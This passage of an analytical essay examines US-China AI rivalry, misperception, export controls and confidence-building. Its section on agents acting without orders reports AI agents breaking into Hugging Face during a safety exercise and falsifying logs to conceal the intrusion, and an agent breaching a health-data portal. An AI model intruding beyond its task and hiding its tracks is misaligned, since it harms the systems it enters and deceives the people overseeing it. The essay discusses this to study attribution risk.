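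Officials may also disagree about how large a gain is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that tests of AI are often inaccurate, so two governments may look at the same models and reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that this uncertainty causes more miscalculation than AI's power does. She would prefer fast, visible progress, so that governments spend less time guessing. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is dangerous in itself, because it encourages developers to neglect safety. Visibility may also not be enough, since the second analyst saw the Chinese release clearly and still inferred too much from it.

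### Washington's reaction to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the final training run of R1's base model at less than $6 million, excluding research, staff and equipment. Many Americans had expected a shortage of advanced chips to keep Chinese developers well behind. On 27 January, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

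President Trump treated R1 that day as ordinary commercial competition. He called it a wake-up call for American industry and added that a cheaper way of building AI could be a good thing. The phrase "Sputnik moment", which made a company's product sound like a state programme, came from an investor, Marc Andreessen, and the press repeated it widely. In April, however, a House of Representatives committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party described DeepSeek as a serious threat to national security. Besides R1's performance, the committee cited user data going to China, censored answers, suspected use of restricted chips and suspected copying of American models.

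Washington therefore had no single reaction to R1, and the more hostile official interpretation took about three months to appear in full. The committee's evidence also varied in how much it revealed about intentions. Censorship shows that a company obeys Chinese law, which even a purely commercial Chinese company must do. Passing user data to the state would reveal more, if the committee could show that it happened.

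After DeepSeek's success, an American who had given a private Chinese company a 20 per cent chance of matching OpenAI could conclude either that the Chinese state had secretly helped or that the 20 per cent was too low. Jervis observed that surprised decision-makers usually blame the rival's motives. But DeepSeek published its methods, and researchers elsewhere reproduced parts of them within weeks, which suggests that the estimate was too low. A government seeking a secret military lead would also have had little reason to give the model away, although it might have done so to win foreign users.

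Some American officials attribute such gains to distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. The Los Angeles Times reports that a White House memo in the spring of 2026 accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. In September the FBI and two other agencies called such efforts by Chinese developers "aggressive, malicious", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and described distillation as common practice. Even if the agencies are right, copying is little evidence of who wants dominance, because a company short of money would copy a better model for the same reason as a state programme in a hurry.

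### Alarm over Mythos

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its capabilities. According to the Los Angeles Times, people across industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. The response suggests that officials do not always infer intention from ability. Beijing may have seen an American weapon and tried to match it, but officials told the newspaper that shared alarm had also prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI before President Trump's state visit to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, recalled that the Trump administration had previously shown little interest in such a dialogue.

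The evidence of alarm is stronger for Washington than for Beijing. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel, whereas the newspaper's account of Chinese reactions comes from Americans. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Despair at falling behind is different from fear of attack, and would more naturally lead a company to want more chips than its government to want a hotline.

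Mythos may have encouraged talks because it exposed a weakness shared by both countries. Chinese and American banks run similar software, and a criminal with a similar model could attack either. In the models described earlier, a danger that both governments recognise makes restraint more attractive, and here it seems to have at least made them more willing to talk. It did not make either side trust the other. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks on AI governance because they saw a winner-takes-all race. Sullivan thought that Chinese officials naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

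Anthropic's decision to restrict access can also look threatening from abroad. A Chinese official may see a dangerous model as part of a national arsenal if only Americans and their allies can use it. If Anthropic had published the model, the same official would have had to worry about criminals and hostile states downloading it. The developer of such a model can't reassure everyone, whether it releases the model or withholds it.

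### Chen Yixin's essay

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the most detailed official Chinese account of the danger from AI on 13 September 2026, in a magazine managed by the country's internet regulator. He listed six risks: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, unequal technological development, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare.

In the cyber passage, Chen comes closest to reacting to particular models. In the Chinese text carried by 金融界 as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which AI finds software weaknesses on an industrial scale and AI systems fight each other. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now carry out complex hacking quickly, which seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure. His claim was about what AI can do, and he did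 not allege in that passage that Anthropic or OpenAI had built the models to attack China.

He did attribute a motive when he discussed unequal development, accusing "countries concerned" of using their lead, in the name of national security, to keep advanced technology from others and monopolise industry standards. The Korea Times took this to mean the United States, which is almost certainly right. But the charge of bad intent is based on American trade policy and doesn't depend on Mythos having been built.

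Chen also held this view before Mythos appeared. In September 2025 he accused certain countries of using their head start to hold back China's cyber industry, as Jiang reported in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025). In April 2026 he listed the technological contest between great powers among six threats to China, alongside terrorism and separatism. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) concluded that the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had frightened Beijing, while MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) emphasised Chen's concern with military AI. He returned to that conflict in September, arguing that AI's role on the battlefield had grown from a supporting one to a key one. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang think in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that smaller wars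 probably speed up military competition by demonstrating what AI can do. The war seems to have mattered to Chen at least as much as a new model did, and Mythos gave him another example of a threat he already believed in.

The minister's remedies included a platform for monitoring AI risks and faster research into computing chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he also calls AI a strategic industry and a new arena of rivalry between major powers. An American analyst could quote these passages as proof that China is racing, while a Chinese reader could read them as self-defense.

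Outside commentators have tended to stress the hostility. 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times he thought the essay showed that Beijing saw foreign models as a direct threat and would approach talks on AI safety as an adversary. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, similarly found that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control and foreign threats. Both are fair summaries of his emphasis, although he also called for open international rules and technological exchange. But Chen runs an intelligence service and writes about foreign threats as part of his job, so the essay is weaker evidence of what China's leaders as a whole believe than one by the science minister would be.

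Chinese reactions to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that same weekend show why it matters who is speaking. Amodei had called for slower AI development worldwide, but also for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". An analyst who quoted the newspaper as Beijing's position would make the Chinese government sound more hostile than its spokesman did. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told *The Korea Times* that both countries are acting more defensively, each wanting to prevent the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology.

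### When an AI agent acts without orders

An intruder in its computers gives a foreign government more to worry about than a test score does. In 2026, some intruders were AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

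OpenAI had not ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and no government was behind it. But if similar agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, investigators would have found a skilled intruder using American technology against a sensitive target and covering its tracks. Until recently, that combination was strong evidence of a state operation, because accidental intrusions do not usually involve attempts to hide them.

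Suppose investigators think a state attack and an accident equally likely, and then find falsified logs. If state attackers falsify logs 80 per cent of the time and accidents produce falsified logs 5 per cent of the time, the chance of a state attack rises to 94 per cent. But if runaway agents falsify logs in 40 per cent of accidents, it rises only to 67 per cent. Investigators who still use the 5 per cent figure will be far too confident that a state attacked, and a leader may have to decide on retaliation before anyone corrects them.

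The correction can take days even when everyone involved has reason to cooperate. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident shows that the company identified its own agents as the probable source of the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended. During such a week, the American government might sincerely deny that any American was responsible. If the denial proved false, the Chinese government could take it for a lie and would be less likely to believe the explanation that followed, much as the British government disbelieved Tirpitz in 1909.

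A government that had ordered an attack could also exploit the confusion, since it could easily blame a runaway agent. The victim would need better evidence than that claim. It could ask for independent investigators to examine the company's records, which an innocent company could allow more easily than a guilty intelligence service. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 will be of little use unless officials can tell which kind has occurred.

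### Sabotage and preventive war

A government that concludes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead may try to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through AI. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert interference in the training of a model, then use open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed this deterrent as a basis for stability. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

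The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff of racing alone, so it could restrain a deliberate racer that reassurance would not stop. To protect the arrangement, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The threat works only if governments can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary progress. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments can see enough to do so. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also expects outsiders to struggle to track a rival's progress towards AGI precisely. He describes preventive attack as a response to "real or imagined progress", and thinks leaders' beliefs about the technology will affect stability more than the true rate of progress.

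False alarms can outnumber real ones when the event is rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance in a given year. Intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80 per cent of the time, but would also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. An alarm would then have only about a 30 per cent chance of being true. To make it more likely true than false, the agencies would have to keep false alarms to about 4 per cent of the years without a bid. The odds a government should require depend on what it plans to do, so it might accept these for sending a spy but should want much better ones before bombing a data centre.

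Sabotage might also make later alarms less reliable. Mueller includes concealment and deception among the ways a state could protect its AI projects from attack. A country that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its data centres even if it had no plan to dominate anyone, and its rival would then have less information and a new reason for suspicion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that a state may enter a confrontation with too much confidence if it doesn't know that a rival has already covertly compromised its systems.

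There are several reasons to doubt that Beijing or Washington would go to war over the other's AI progress. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal what it could and put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. This argument would be weaker if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage.

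James Fearon, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would provide such an advantage. He argues that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons could still devastate an invader, because the invader could never test a disarming strike in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. If leaders on both sides accepted this, they would have much less reason for a preventive attack, but a leader who has not heard the argument or does not believe it might still launch one.

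### When the alarm is justified

A government can be right to fear a model even if it misjudges the model's developers. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States would attack their power grid in a crisis over Taiwan. If a new model raises the chance that such an attack would succeed from 10 to 40 per cent, the risk of a successful attack quadruples from 3 to 12 per cent, even though the officials have learned nothing new about American intentions.

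Good intentions at the company that built the model would not remove this danger. Thieves could steal the model, other developers could match it, and a government could requisition it in wartime. Intentions can also change faster than defences can be built, so an official who waited for proof of hostility before protecting a hospital's computers would probably be too late.

For this reason, Chen's warning about hacking is sound whether or not his suspicion of the United States is justified. It supports measures that make sense against any attacker, such as repairing vulnerable software and keeping hospitals and power stations running when their networks fail, but it does not by itself support racing for a lead or sabotaging an American laboratory, because the case for those depends on the US government's intentions.

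A government that wants to find the weaknesses in its own networks before an intruder does will want the strongest model it can get, and that model can also find weaknesses in other countries' networks. If China builds one to defend its own networks, analysts in Washington will see a sudden gain in Chinese hacking ability and have to decide what it means.

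## Evidence that governments and companies are racing on purpose

A strong AI model gives little evidence of why a country built it, so analysts have to watch for situations in which fear and ambition lead to different choices. The table lists four such situations, with predictions based on security dilemma theory and the game models, not on a study of past races.

| What to observe | Racing because of misperception | Deliberate racing | What could mislead an observer |
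|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when clearly ahead | Slows down, or spends part of the lead on safety | Tries to widen the lead | A frightened leader may not believe it is ahead |
| Response to reassurance | Reciprocates, perhaps after a delay | Takes the benefit and keeps racing | The gesture may be too small to reassure anyone |
| Willingness to accept inspection | Accepts if the rival does too and military secrets are safe | Refuses, or opens only unimportant sites | A weak state may refuse in order to hide its weakness |
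| Stated aims | Parity, or safety from attack | Primacy | Politicians speak to voters as well as to rivals |

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its AI programme, so there is no evidence yet on inspection, but there is some on the other three.

### American statements about winning

American leaders say they want primacy. In September 2026 President Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He thinks his country is ahead and still refuses to slow down, which is how a deliberate racer would behave.

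Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the same thing but sounds more frightened. In June he called a Chinese lead the "biggest risk" in AI for the United States (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In November he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This resembles Jervis's "deep" security dilemma, in which a state feels safe only if it is stronger than its rival. Reassurance about China's present aims would not help much if Bessent believes that any Chinese lead would be intolerable.

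Bessent has criticised "alarmism" about AI but also favoured more cooperation with China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he said one purpose of the new dialogue between the two governments was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". These remarks show that he recognises the danger of misperception, but a deliberate racer would also want to avoid an accidental war. In September, Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

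A government can easily say it intends to win, but saying so gives a rival better evidence of its intentions than a promise of restraint would, because alarming the rival puts the government at a disadvantage. Trump and Bessent may also have had a domestic reason to talk about winning, since they were arguing with Americans who wanted to regulate AI companies, and competition with China is a convenient argument against regulation.

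### The chip rule of November 2026

Export controls are better evidence than speeches because they cost American companies sales. The United States already banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent access to them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms restrictions. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also generally need a licence, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them.

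The rule's limit equals the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar processing power to train its V3 model in 2024, and frontier models have since grown much larger. The rule therefore affects far more than attempts to build the most powerful AI. It also applies to ordinary Chinese companies, although it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

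Such a broad rule suggests that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI in general, but a government that feared only Chinese military AI might write the same rule, because it could not be sure that a civilian company renting chips in Malaysia would keep the resulting model from the Chinese army. The official explanation supports both interpretations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a gap in existing controls to protect national security, while the bureau describes its mission as including "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership".

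The rule's timing could look hostile, but a scandal had also put pressure on the administration to act quickly, regardless of the message it wanted to send Beijing. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping. A government trying to reassure China would probably have waited a week. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned only days before the rule came out, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting chips to China.

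American officials also disagreed among themselves. In its announcement, the Commerce Department took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. A Chinese analyst trying to work out what the Americans intend may be looking at a compromise between officials who want different things.

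The US government has also allowed chip sales that a government determined to hold China back would have blocked. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weakened AI chip, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and by late 2026 Chinese buyers could obtain licences for the more powerful H200. The Trump administration has therefore, at least sometimes, preferred money or better trade relations to the largest possible lead.

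### What the companies' positions reveal

AI companies talk about national primacy too. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. Chhabra (2025) had earlier complained, in Senate testimony for Anthropic, that the Biden administration had been too slow to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that a company spokesperson spoke the same week of the importance of America and its allies "winning the AI race".

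Anthropic says it wants the United States to lead China partly because a lead would make restraint possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the two countries were level, it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward unless there was very strong evidence of danger. He was describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which a large lead gives one side room to slow down. Anthropic adds that a lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. However, a government with a lead may decide to keep it. Trump already thinks the United States is ahead, and he treats the lead as a reason to continue.

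The companies' positions on China also match their commercial interests. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and wants to deny their developers chips, while Nvidia sells chips and has argued that chip restrictions do not slow China down. Either company could believe what it says, but its statements would probably be much the same if it cared only about profit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the industry as a race for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A race of this kind would continue even if China stopped developing AI.

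The $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend this year shows that the companies are racing one another on purpose, but not that they are racing China. To show the latter, an analyst would need to find spending that made sense only for national reasons, such as a company building far more than its customers would pay for because the government had promised to cover the loss.

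### Whether China wants artificial general intelligence

Chinese policy emphasises using AI throughout the economy. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races instead of one. In his view, the United States is concentrating on AGI, while China is putting AI into factories, humanoid robots and connected devices. Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, agrees that Chinese leaders are "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, and thinks this is why they found American warnings about losing control of AI rather abstract.

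Remler, the former State Department official, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI. He argues that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. The heads of China's top laboratories have complained openly about this shortage, and some have said that they may never catch their American competitors. Sheehan adds that the laboratories lack money. When he spoke, OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, about 40 times as much as the leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies.

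The laboratories' complaints are fairly credible. A company that needs investors and talented staff harms itself by admitting that it may never catch up, though it might accept that harm if it hoped for government help. An estimate reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* also supports the complaints. It puts the combined computing power of Huawei's chips at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic cited the analysis behind these figures to support tighter controls, so they deserve some caution.

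But while chips are scarce, what Chinese laboratories do doesn't show what they or their government want. A China that wanted AGI but had too few chips would train smaller models, work on efficiency and sell practical applications, and so would a China that cared mainly about applications. Kennedy and Remler could therefore both find support for their views in the same laboratories. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would have to see what happens when chips become easier to get. Remler's would become more likely if the government directed most of the new supply to a few very large training runs, and Kennedy's would if the supply went mainly to factories, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

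China has already faced a limited version of this choice. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably let its laboratories buy every good chip they could while the domestic industry caught up. The small number of orders therefore suggests that Beijing puts independence from American suppliers ahead of speed, which counts against the view that China is racing to AGI. However, Chinese companies could have been renting chips abroad, and Bessent had a political interest in presenting American policy as a success.

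China's drive to make its own chips is consistent with both a fear that its rival will cut off its supplies and a plan to compete for first place over the long term. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, already treated semiconductors as a priority seven years before the United States introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The controls cannot have created the policy, but they gave China a much stronger reason to pursue it.

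Some Americans suspect that China's focus on AI applications is cover for a secret AGI programme. Chip shortages make a very large programme less likely, because it would have to take chips from laboratories that already say they have too few. A smaller one could be easier to hide. The *Los Angeles Times* describes a more ordinary kind of deception, in which Beijing exaggerates its weakness to win concessions. Many in Washington believe China did this when it joined the World Trade Organization. American negotiators should therefore check Chinese claims of backwardness against independent evidence, even if there is no secret programme.

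China's responses to earlier American moves reveal little about its aims. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, then softened this to a warning about risks. China's commerce ministry noted the change but said the guidance was still discriminatory, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). It added, "Tripping others won't make you run faster." The ministry offered no concession in return, but the United States had given up almost nothing.

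That same month the Trump administration moved to drop a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world. Bishop (2025) reported in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* that researchers at an institute with links to China's Ministry of State Security described American policy as entering a new era of "AI containment". China gained little from the move to drop the rule, since the ban on selling it advanced chips remained. Neither episode tested how Beijing would respond to an offer that mattered to it.

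### Amodei's offer to slow down

A more serious proposal came on 12 September 2026, from a company rather than a government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown that AI agents could cause harm nobody intended. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

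Amodei's plan had three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

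The plan came with conditions on China. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects would overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that such projects could then "militarily dominate democracies". According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington to keep denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to block smuggling and remote access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

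The slowdown and the chip controls are parts of one argument. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead. They can spend up to 12 months on extra safety work before Chinese laboratories catch up, or six months if they want to keep half their lead. If the Chinese close the gap to three months, the Americans have three months at most, which gives them a reason to hurry. Anything that holds China back gives the Americans more time to be careful, so China would be delayed to make room for American caution.

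China's foreign ministry replied by warning against fearmongering and confrontation. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". *Global Times* said the essay was full of provisions for containing China, and interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once a company says its technology will decide national security, it stops being an ordinary company and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

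Trump rejected a slowdown, calling such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Kumari (2026) observes in *AI slow down* that Trump and Amodei disagreed about speed but both wanted to keep the American lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson also ruled out a moratorium because of China.

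In another *Global Times* article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published on 16 September, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Amodei's plan and the politicians' refusal to slow down served the same purpose of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going.

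### Whether Beijing misread the essay

The Chinese reading of Amodei's terms was largely accurate. He wanted to preserve the American lead and asked for restrictions that would hold China back. Shultz (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". *Global Times* was wrong only to suggest that he had hidden the aim of containment behind talk of safety, since he stated it openly.

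The commerce ministry's argument was weaker when it treated the essay as proof of what the United States was pursuing. Amodei runs a private company, and the president had just rejected his main proposal. The ministry could have cited American export controls instead, which are government policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* makes a similar mistake about China by attributing the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, although it came from a newspaper editorial.

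Several Chinese commentators also treated Amodei's concern for safety as a pretext, but the evidence is against them or at least unclear. Most of his plan would restrict American companies, including his own, and Anthropic accepted the outside evaluators without asking China for anything. A company that wanted only to hurt its Chinese competitors could have asked for chip controls alone, as Anthropic had done before. Amodei could still have had commercial reasons, since a leading company loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down.

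The experts had a point in claiming that slowing down and speeding up are both containment, because both camps wanted to stay ahead of China. The claim still deserves some suspicion, since it resembles the US Air Force's habit of counting every result of its search for Soviet missiles as proof. However, an American offer to relax the chip controls would have been evidence against it.

Beijing's refusal of Amodei's terms is also weak evidence of Chinese ambition. Even if China wanted only security, it would have good reason to reject a deal that kept it in second place, especially with a rival whose president talks about winning. Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wanted Beijing's help while restricting China's access to chips. Suppose that 80 per cent of states seeking security and 90 per cent of states seeking dominance would refuse such a deal. Someone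 who thought it 50 per cent likely that China seeks dominance should then raise that estimate to only 53 per cent after a refusal.

A more attractive offer would better test whether China seeks security or dominance. The United States could propose relaxing some controls as China lets inspectors confirm that it is limiting its largest training runs. If 30 per cent of security-seeking governments and 80 per cent of dominance-seeking ones would refuse, a refusal would raise the probability that China seeks dominance to 73 per cent. But the United States would risk part of its lead by running this test, and Amodei thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is too great to take that risk.

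### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think Amodei and others are creating the danger they describe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises him for ignoring the security dilemma and argues that his hostility towards China makes an arms race more likely. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could prompt Beijing to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

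Talk can have this effect by changing how each country sees the other's companies. When an American executive says that AI will decide who dominates the world, a Chinese official has reason to treat the executive's company as part of the American arsenal. The official might then fund a Chinese competitor, and Americans could cite that funding as proof that China was racing all along. Liu's remark about strategic infrastructure suggests that some Chinese observers already see American AI companies as part of that arsenal.

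The claim that China would use a lead to dominate also involves a lot of guesswork. Bauschard asks what a lead in AI would consist of, since one country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and engineers. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of being dogmatic and unwilling to consider evidence against its views. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an official Chinese trade institute, told Qi that Americans expect others to do to them what they would do to others. This is plausible, given the experiments in which people assumed that their rivals thought as they did, but an official institute has reasons to present Chinese aims as harmless.

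Bauschard accepts that the United States and China are competing, whatever people call it. Bauschard argues that their interests conflict and that it would be reckless for Americans to stop developing AI and hope that others followed. AI is useful to armies and businesses, so both countries would want it even if nobody called it a race. Chinese models have also improved quickly. Qi cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. American companies would notice such a close competitor even if politicians never mentioned it.

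Both sides of this argument can be right, because competition need not be a contest for permanent dominance. Companies in many industries compete fiercely without their governments fearing conquest. Talk of a decisive victory probably affects how dangerous the competition becomes more than whether it happens. If leaders believe the loser will never recover, they will accept greater risks and find compromise harder to defend at home.

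### Racing on purpose because of a mistake

A government can intend to win and still be acting on a misperception. Suppose American officials decide to build AGI before China because they believe China is trying to dominate the world with it. They are racing on purpose, and would say so. But if Sullivan is right about Chinese priorities, and the officials would stop racing if they learned this, then they are racing because of a false belief. Statements such as Trump's show that a government wants to win, but not whether it would still want to if it understood its rival correctly.

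The belief that a Chinese lead would be disastrous assumes that China wants such a lead, can get it, would intend to use it against other countries, and would gain enough power from it to succeed. Evidence about Chinese investment plans could correct a mistake about whether China wants a lead, and counting chips could correct a mistake about whether it can get one. No present evidence could settle whether China would intend to use a lead against other countries, because that depends on future leaders as well as Xi. Whether a lead would give China enough power to succeed is a question about technology and war, and American experiments could do more to answer it than any Chinese assurance.

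People who use the same language about racing China might also respond differently to learning the truth about China. Amodei says he wants to slow down and China is one of the main obstacles, so proof of Chinese restraint should change his position. Bessent might be satisfied with proof that China could not pull ahead. Trump has given no sign that Chinese restraint would lead him to slow down, and he might see it as a chance to win more easily. A Chinese concession could therefore strengthen Americans who want to slow down without changing the president's policy.

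A false belief about a rival can also become true when a government acts on it. Suppose China was mainly interested in AI applications in 2025, but the United States restricted its access to chips because American officials thought it was pursuing AGI. If Chinese leaders then concluded that only a lead in AI could protect them from further restrictions, they might start an AGI programme. American officials would then be right about what China wanted, and proof that they had been wrong in 2025 would no longer give them a reason to stop.

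## What confidence-building measures have done, from the Cold War to 2026

A government's misperception of a rival is easier to correct before the government acts on it than afterwards, when the rival may have become as hostile as the government feared. The United States and the Soviet Union designed their confidence-building measures to correct misperceptions at that earlier stage. The measures worked in different ways because leaders in a crisis, captains at sea and generals watching an exercise make different mistakes.

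### A direct line between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev and Kennedy struggled to exchange messages quickly. One of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to arrive in full. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that his embassy gave its urgent cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened at the end of August. It carried typed text instead of speech, so that each side had time to translate a message and think about it.

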